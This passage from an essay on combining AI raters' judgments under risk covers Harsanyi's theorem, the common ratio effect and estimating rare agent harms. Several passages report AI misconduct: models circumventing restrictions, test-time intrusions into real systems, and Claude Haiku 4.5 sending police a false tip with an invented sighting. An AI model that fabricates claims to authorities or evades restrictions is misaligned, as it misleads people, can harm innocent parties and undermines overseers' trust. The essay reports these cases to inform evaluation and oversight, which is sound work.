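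It is better to find out why the rater refuses. The rater may not grasp how small the probability is, may object to the question, or may assume that the slow method has no risk. That assumption is false on a real computer, because the disk could fail during the extra two minutes the slow method takes. A disk with a 1% chance of failing in a year has about a 1 in 26 million chance of failing in any two minutes. The developer can explain this and then offer a fast command with a 1 in 100 million chance of deletion. Someone who cares only about keeping the files should now choose the fast command. A rater who still refuses probably objects to something other than the probability, such as the agent causing the loss.

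For raters who keep their answer, the developer can record a rule instead of a utility, such as "never run an irreversible command without asking". An agent can follow this rule, but not one that forbids any chance of losing files, because every option carries some chance of that.

### When one outcome makes the whole system unusable

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's argument about offensive text also applies to deleted files. Suppose a company prefers agent X to agent Y, but its security policy bans any agent with a known deletion fault. If both agents develop the same fault and delete everything once in 10,000 runs, the policy bans both and the company becomes indifferent between them, which seems to violate the independence axiom.

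This violates independence if the possibility of deletion makes the agent unusable even for users who never lose a file. The value of a successful run then depends on what could have happened in other runs, which utilities assigned to individual outcomes can't represent. If users leave only after losing their files, the developer can include their departure in the description of the deletion, and expected utility still works.

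Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore recommend rating individual outputs only where no outcome can make the system unusable, for example because the system serves a limited group of users who can lose only so much. They consider independence a safe assumption for the professional translators who judge machine translation. An agent with access to a company's files doesn't meet this condition. The developer can instead set a maximum deletion rate and use the reward model only to compare agents that don't exceed it. This matches how the company decides, but a ranking with a cut-off doesn't follow expected utility, which Harsanyi's theorem requires of both the group and each person.

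### Rating risky actions or separating severity from probability

A developer can ask raters to judge the whole action: "The command saves two minutes and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deleting the files. Should the agent run it?" The answer reflects the rater's attitude to risk, any objection to the action itself, and whatever distortion the small probability causes. If an update reduces the risk to 1 in 100,000, the developer has to ask again.

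Under the other protocol, raters judge only how bad each outcome is, and the probabilities are measured. If deletion is as bad as losing 19,200 minutes, the fast command has an expected loss of 1.92 minutes and saves 2. After the update, the expected loss falls to 0.19 minutes, and raters don't have to answer any more questions. Raters never see a probability of 1 in 10,000, so they can't overweight it. A developer who wants more caution than maximizing expected utility provides can add it openly, for instance by using conditional value at risk.

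Measuring such a small probability takes a lot of data. Even after 30,000 runs without a deletion, we can be 95% confident only that the risk is below 1 in 10,000. Estimating a risk of 1 in 10,000 to within about 10% takes around 100 deletions, or about a million runs. A simulator with copied files can supply these runs if the agent behaves there as it does with real files. Developers already monitor agents for behaviour this rare. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Anthropic found through monitoring that its model Claude Mythos Preview circumvented restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 completions.

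The estimated probability of a rare harm can depend more on which kinds of runs are counted than on how many. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude models might have had internet access. The search found three cases of intrusion into real systems. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds found these three and one more. The incident rate was therefore about 1 in 47,000 transcripts in the narrower search and 1 in 120 million in the wider one. Neither rate is the risk for an agent in ordinary use, and a developer who multiplied severity by the wrong one could be off by a factor of more than 2,000.

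For risks this small, it is still better to start by separating severity from probability, because a developer can measure the probability more accurately by collecting more data, whereas how raters weight tiny probabilities is unknown. But the calculation uses expected utility, whether or not raters accept that rule. So the developer should also show some raters what the resulting policy does over 1,000 uses, including the 9.5% chance of deletion, and ask whether they would accept it. If most refuse, either the severity estimate is too low or they object to a risk that is acceptable under expected utility.

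### A false tip to the police

Both protocols require someone to know which outcomes are possible. A case from July 2026 shows how hard this can be. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given its model Claude Haiku 4.5 the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model filled in the form and submitted it.

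Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description in the area". The page contained no description. Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited sending forms.

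The tip ended up as spam and never reached investigators. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic grouped the case with incidents that had "minimal real-world impact". A rater who judged only the outcome might agree. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for taking two months to tell them.

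A rater who saw the record just before the model sent the form would have had to consider what else could happen. Detectives might spend a day on the tip, a family might hear of a new witness, or an innocent person might come under suspicion. Nobody had measured how often false tips lead to any of these.

The rater could still have reached a decision without those figures. Completing one more example task was worth perhaps two minutes of a developer's time. If a detective's minute counts as much as a developer's, an eight-hour day of detective work is worth 240 times as much as the task. Sending the form would therefore be acceptable only if the chance of wasting such a day was below 1 in 240, even ignoring the worse outcomes. Police publish these forms so they can follow up on what people send, so a rater would have little reason to expect a chance that low.

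Severity ratings would have helped only if the list of possible harms had included false police tips. A rater looking at the whole action could have caught the false tip without such a list, because comparing the message with the page would show that the model had invented a sighting. Many raters would also reject the message because it was a lie to the police, whatever the chance of harm. A list of outcomes and probabilities leaves out that objection unless the developer counts the lie itself as an outcome.

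## Combining raters when their choices violate expected utility

Developers usually train a single policy on the judgments of many raters. Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up the raters' utilities if each rater's preferences follow expected utility. If they don't, the policy can violate a preference that all the raters share.

### A unanimous preference that no rewards can follow

Suppose all raters have the common ratio pattern. In question 1, they strictly prefer an adequate reply for certain to an 80% chance of an excellent one. In question 2, they strictly prefer a 20% chance of the excellent reply to a 25% chance of the adequate one. A failed gamble gives the user a useless reply. By the Pareto condition, the group has the same two preferences. Now take a policy that maximises expected reward, with a reward of 0 for the useless reply, a for the adequate one and e for the excellent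 one. To follow the raters in question 1, it needs

a > 0.8e.

To follow them in question 2, it needs

0.2e > 0.25a, and therefore 0.8e > a.

No rewards satisfy both conditions, so the policy goes against a unanimous preference on at least one question. The proof doesn't depend on how the developer learned the rewards or weighted the raters, so neither more data nor different weights would help.

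Real raters rarely agree so completely, since many people don't show the common ratio effect. But under the Pareto condition, one rater's preference also decides the group's choice when everyone else is indifferent, so a single rater who shows the effect can create the same conflict. This would happen, for example, if the replies were illustrations for that rater's own website and nobody else minded which one the rater got.

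The conflict affects behaviour only if the system faces both kinds of choice. A chatbot that only chooses between reliable replies and gambles with a high chance of success can match the raters' choice in question 1 with any a above 0.8e. An agent whose actions often fail for reasons beyond its control also faces choices like question 2, where the same rewards would lead it to choose the option the raters rejected.

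### Rank-dependent preferences and a coin flip

Problems remain even if the group avoids this conflict by giving up expected utility too, and keeps only a much weaker requirement called statewise dominance. This requires the group to find one option at least as good as another if the first gives the group at least as good a result however the uncertainty turns out.

Suppose two raters weight probabilities as in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 study. Each values a coin flip between two gains at 0.42 times the value of the better gain plus 0.58 times the value of the worse. The group treats the raters alike, so it is indifferent to which of them gets the better result.

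1. A coin decides which rater gets a result worth x and which gets a worse one, worth y. Since the group doesn't mind who gets which, dominance makes the flip as good as deciding in advance. Each rater values the flip at 0.42x + 0.58y, so by the Pareto condition it is also as good as giving both raters that value for certain. For the group, x for one rater and y for the other is therefore as good as 0.42x + 0.58y for each.
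2. In a second flip, the first rater gets 1 on heads and 0 on tails, and the second gets 0.5 either way. By step 1, the result on heads is as good as 0.71 for each, and the result on tails is as good as 0.21 for each. Each rater values a coin flip between 0.71 and 0.21 at 0.42. So the second flip is as good as 0.42 for each.
3. But the first rater values a flip between 1 and 0 at 0.42, and the second rater has 0.5 for certain. By the Pareto condition, the second flip is as good as 0.42 for the first rater and 0.5 for the second, which is better than 0.42 for each.

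Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other. If the raters weighted each side of the coin at 0.5, both steps would give 0.5 for each side and would agree.

### What the theorems assume and prove

In *Social Aggregation Without the Expected Utility Hypothesis*, Blackorby, Donaldson and Mongin (2004) require the group to respect unanimous preferences both before and after the uncertainty resolves, without assuming that anyone follows expected utility. They prove three impossibility results for the case where people have their own probabilities and these can vary. If everyone uses the same objective probabilities, as in a gamble with stated chances, the requirements allow some departures from expected utility, including some versions of prospect theory.

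Rank-dependent preferences, in which an outcome's weight depends on how it ranks among the other outcomes, are much harder to aggregate. *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty* (Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud, 2007) describes the earlier result as showing that aggregating such preferences is "essentially impossible". The likely reason is that the Pareto condition and dominance together force each person's valuation to be a sum with a separate term for each event. The 1979 version of prospect theory can take this form, but the rank-dependent 1992 version can't.

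Mongin and Pivato (2015), in *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects*, reach a stronger conclusion from these assumptions:

- The group's ranking is complete, transitive and continuous.
- It respects the Pareto condition for uncertain prospects, in a slightly weakened form.
- It satisfies statewise dominance, and the group ranks settled results the same way whatever event occurs.
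- Raising one person's utility in one event, with everything else unchanged, is an improvement.
- The possible allocations of utility vary without gaps, and the same allocations are possible in every event.

It follows that every person and the group maximise expected utility, all with the same probabilities. These needn't be the stated probabilities, since they are inferred from preferences. If all raters gave a 10% event a weight of 19% whatever its consequences, their choices could still be consistent with the theorem. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) also starts from weak assumptions, and extends Harsanyi's result to populations of different sizes without assuming expected utility theory.

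Other results concern events without stated probabilities, as when an agent acts in an unfamiliar system. Gajdos and colleagues assume that everyone's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that independence holds within a limited set of options, such as those whose result doesn't depend on the unknown event. They also assume that each person cares about some choice that leaves everyone else indifferent. If the group respects unanimous strict preferences, its valuation of the relevant options must be a weighted sum of the individuals' valuations. Anyone who isn't neutral towards the uncertainty must then get either all of the weight or none.

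An example in their paper is easy to adapt to chatbots. One rater assigns a utility of 1 to a short reply and 0 to a long one, and a second rater does the opposite. An agent can let an event of unknown probability decide which reply it sends. Both raters judge uncertain actions by the worst case, so both value this action at 0. If the group weights the raters equally, it values either reply at 0.5 but the uncertain action at 0, even though that action always produces one of the two replies.

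Zuber proves a similar result for a wider class of preferences. His theorem assumes that people satisfy independence when they know the probabilities, so it doesn't cover raters with the common ratio pattern. Under the theorem, people must also share the same beliefs.

Allowing people to be undecided doesn't remove this requirement. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura, 2025) considers people who regard some probability distributions as more plausible than others and may leave comparisons open. The group has to ignore somebody's preferences unless at least one distribution is among the most plausible for everyone. A developer can reduce this problem by measuring the probabilities and telling them to raters, if the raters believe them.

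### Keeping Harsanyi's structure without independence

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, show that some of Harsanyi's approach survives without completeness, continuity or independence. They assume a single ranking of individual prospects that applies to everyone and already includes comparisons between people. For a fixed population, they add three axioms:

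- The group considers only the chances that each person faces.
- If everyone is certain to share the same fate, the group ranks lotteries as each individual would.
- Exchanging people's positions makes no difference, even within one branch of a lottery.

The group then ranks lotteries as a person would if they had an equal chance of being any of its members. This approach can accommodate people who refuse any risk of a catastrophe, however small, because it doesn't require continuity.

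However, it can violate the Pareto condition. Suppose four users all have the common ratio pattern, and three of them will get a useless reply whatever happens. The fourth can have either an adequate reply for certain or an 80% chance of an excellent one. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the four would have a 25% chance of the adequate reply under the first option and a 20% chance of the excellent one under the gamble. That person prefers the 20% chance, so the group chooses the gamble. But the fourth user prefers the certain adequate reply, and the choice affects nobody else.

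McCarthy and colleagues prove that, under their axioms, a full Pareto condition is essentially equivalent to independence. The single ranking is also hard to justify when raters differ in their attitudes to risk.

### Treating violations as errors

A developer may decide that the violations are only noise and that the raters' underlying preferences follow expected utility. Harsanyi's theorem then applies to those preferences. This is reasonable if repeated choices show no systematic pattern, but it causes errors if the violations are systematic.

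Suppose every rater finds the adequate reply as good as a 90% chance of the excellent one, but finds a 25% chance of the adequate reply as good as a 17.5% chance of the excellent one. The two answers imply utilities of 0.9 and 0.7 for the adequate reply. A developer who treats the difference as noise might fit a utility of 0.8. The policy would then give up a guaranteed adequate reply for an 85% chance of the excellent one, a trade every rater would refuse.

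Alternatively, the developer can correct each rater's answers for probability weighting and loss aversion and add up the resulting utilities. The corrected preferences follow expected utility by construction, so Harsanyi's theorem applies to them. But the Pareto condition holds only for the corrected preferences. If every rater answered like the one in the earlier pharmacist example, the summed utilities would favour a policy that all of the raters rejected.

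Overruling a unanimous preference sometimes seems right. Suppose one rater likes formal messages and thinks an agent has a 90% chance of writing one. Another likes informal messages and thinks the agent has a 90% chance of writing an informal one. If each gives the preferred style a utility of 1, the other style 0 and a neutral template 0.6, both prefer the agent to the template. But any message the agent writes will please only one of them, so their average utility will be 0.5, less than the 0.6 they would get from the template.

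Economists call this spurious unanimity because people agree for conflicting reasons. Mongin (2016) criticises the Pareto principle on these grounds. Zuber describes proposals to apply the principle only when people have the same beliefs. That restriction doesn't help with the common ratio proof, because all the raters read the same probabilities and agree about which replies are better. To overrule them, the developer has to argue that their shared way of weighing probabilities is a mistake. That argument is hard to defend if the raters understand the case for independence and still keep their answers.

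### Giving up expected utility for the group

If all raters have identical preferences, the group can adopt them, including the common ratio pattern. For raters who want different things, the coin example shows that dropping expected utility isn't enough. The group may also have to drop statewise dominance, and could then prefer an action that it would regret choosing however the uncertainty turned out. Zuber notes that dropping dominance also raises the problem of time consistency. A group might choose an action in advance and then want to reverse the choice after an event that it had already allowed for.

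Fairness provides a separate argument for relaxing expected utility for the group. Suppose an agent has time to help only one of two users, who would benefit equally. With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum is the same whether the agent picks the first user or flips a coin. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that a coin flip can be fairer. A group that is indifferent about which user is helped but strictly prefers the coin flip violates independence, even if both users satisfy it.

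According to Mongin and Pivato, welfare economists usually keep expected utility for the group and give up the Pareto condition for uncertain prospects. The group still respects people's agreement about certain outcomes, but its treatment of risk may differ from theirs. A developer takes this approach by asking raters only how severe each outcome is, then multiplying severity by measured probabilities. Raters can then violate expected utility, but the developer needs a severity scale that doesn't come from their ordinary choices between gambles.

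### Using bounds on utilities

Bound queries leave a range of possible utilities. Suppose they show that an adequate response is worth between 0.85 and 0.95 to one rater and between 0.15 and 0.25 to another, on a scale where a harmful response is 0 and an excellent one is 1. The developer can record that a rater prefers one lottery to another only if the first has higher expected utility under every utility function in that rater's range, and leave other comparisons open. This avoids having to pick a single value from each range.

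*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) extends Harsanyi's theorem to preferences like these. The extension is meant for people who cannot compare some options and for people whose preferences an observer has only partly identified. It assumes that the raters' and the group's preferences satisfy the usual axioms except completeness, with a slightly stronger continuity axiom. It also requires a technical condition, which holds if a finite number of linear inequalities define each rater's range, as they do after a finite number of bound queries.

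If the group satisfies the Pareto condition, every utility function in the group's range is a weighted sum of one function from each rater's range, with no negative weights, plus a constant. If the group respects only unanimous indifference, the sum may also subtract one of a rater's possible utility functions, so the developer needs the full Pareto condition to rule this out.

| Weight on the first rater | Group utility of the adequate response |
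|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 to 0.60 |
| Anything from 40% to 60% | 0.43 to 0.67 |

The group prefers a policy with a 70% chance of the excellent response and a 30% chance of the harmful one, because 0.7 is above both ranges. It rejects a policy with a 40% chance of the excellent response, because 0.4 is below both. A 55% chance leaves the comparison undecided. If the weights are fixed at 50%, more bound queries might settle it. If the developer can't decide on the weights, more bound queries would not settle it, because even exact utilities of 0.9 and 0.2 would leave a range of 0.48 to 0.62.

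Danan and colleagues allow the group to be more decisive than its members. If two raters both had a range of 0.5 to 0.6, the group could treat 0.6 as exact. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) propose an additional condition, Pareto\*, that prevents this. Under Pareto\*, if no rater finds one lottery at least as good as another, the group may not do so either.

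For example, suppose one rater prefers the adequate response to a gamble and everyone else is undecided. The ordinary Pareto condition has no effect here, but Pareto\* stops the group from ranking the gamble at least as high as the response. Kurata and Nakamura assume that everyone ranks at least one pair of outcomes the same way, which is true when raters share anchors. Under this assumption, Pareto\* holds exactly when, for every way of choosing one possible utility for each rater, some weighted sum of those utilities is in the group's range. Together, the two Pareto conditions ensure that if all raters have the same range, the group has it too.

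The extra condition makes most sense for raters who are truly undecided. If a range is wide only because the developer has asked few questions, asking more to narrow it is better than preserving it. When the raters are undecided, the policy still has to do something, but an agent could ask the user before acting.

Allowing incomplete preferences doesn't solve the common ratio problem, because Danan and colleagues still assume independence. No utility function fits a rater whose choices show the common ratio pattern, so there is no range to record.

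The developer could instead use a range that covers both of the rater's answers, which would be 0.7 to 0.9 for the rater whose answers imply 0.9 with a sure option and 0.7 without one. The policy would accept a 95% chance of the excellent reply in place of the adequate one and refuse a 60% chance, and both decisions agree with both answers. At 80%, the developer would record the rater as undecided, although the rater had expressed two clear preferences. This is a cautious way to use conflicting data, but Harsanyi's theorem then applies to a deliberately incomplete description of the rater.

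### Weights and welfare

Even if every rater satisfies all the axioms, the developer still has to choose how to weight them, with or without shared anchors. Choices over gambles also don't prove that vNM utility measures welfare. Suppose two users each have a vNM utility equal to the square root of their welfare, so they are averse to risks in welfare. Policy A gives one user a welfare of 1 and the other 0, while policy B gives both 0.36. Total welfare is higher under A (1 versus 0.72), but Harsanyi's sum with equal weights favours B, because the vNM utilities add up to 1.2 under B and 1 under A.

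This example illustrates Sen's objection to calling Harsanyi's result utilitarian. In a passage that Fleurbaey and Mongin quote, Sen complains that the theorem contains "no independent concept of individual utilities" whose sum is social welfare. The economist John Weymark added that even adding utilities is a choice. Squaring each user's vNM utility would represent the same preferences, but the group's formula would no longer be a simple sum.

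Fleurbaey and Mongin's reply, which starts from a classical utilitarian who ranks settled outcomes by total welfare, relies on these assumptions:

- Each person's preferences follow expected utility.
- Each person prefers settled outcomes in which their own welfare is higher.
- Welfare and vNM utility both vary continuously, and different people's welfare can vary independently.
- The utilitarian's ranking can be extended to lotteries so that it follows expected utility and respects unanimous indifference.

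By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking must be a weighted sum of vNM utilities. For settled outcomes, it must also agree with total welfare. No weighted sum does both for the square-root users. Total welfare is higher when either user gets 1 and the other gets 0 than when both get 0.36. Since the square root of 0.36 is 0.6, the weighted sum agrees in both cases only if each user has more than 60% of the total weight. Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that the two rankings can agree only if each person's welfare is itself a vNM utility, up to the choice of zero and unit.

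The reply is convincing for a utilitarian who accepts the last assumption. Someone who thinks users are too cautious for their own good could reject it and rank lotteries by expected total welfare even when everyone prefers something else. Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge that critics can reject the expected utility or Pareto conditions on their own merits. Their result also doesn't determine how much weight each person should get.

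The reply isn't available for raters who violate expected utility, because they have no vNM utility to compare with their welfare. McCarthy and colleagues point out that if Sen and Weymark are right, classical utilitarians may never have been committed to expected utility theory. A developer with an independent measure of users' welfare could then add up that welfare directly. Gambles would help the developer predict what users will accept, but not define the total.

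### Objections to aggregating preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to aggregation even when people's preferences are coherent. They argue that raters often answer a narrower question than which response they prefer overall. One may judge whether a reply is harmful and another whether it is helpful, and treating both answers as complete preferences mixes up the two standards. Aggregated preferences also may not match people's welfare or what they would find morally acceptable. People may have an incentive to misreport their preferences, and finding the best policy for everyone's preferences at once may be computationally intractable.

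They would instead align each AI system with norms that suit its role and are negotiated by the people it affects. They also deny that rational agents must follow expected utility, which supports raters whose choices still show the common ratio pattern after reflection. For people who can't fully compare their values, they suggest representations such as ranges of utility, which would fit Danan and colleagues' theorem if the other axioms held.

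Negotiation would still have to settle questions about risk. People who agree that a medical assistant should be accurate and helpful may disagree about how many wrong answers they would accept to get fewer unnecessary referrals. A gamble question can make that disagreement precise without requiring the developer to add up their utilities. They could then agree on a limit on the rate of wrong answers, even if no utility function represents their choices.
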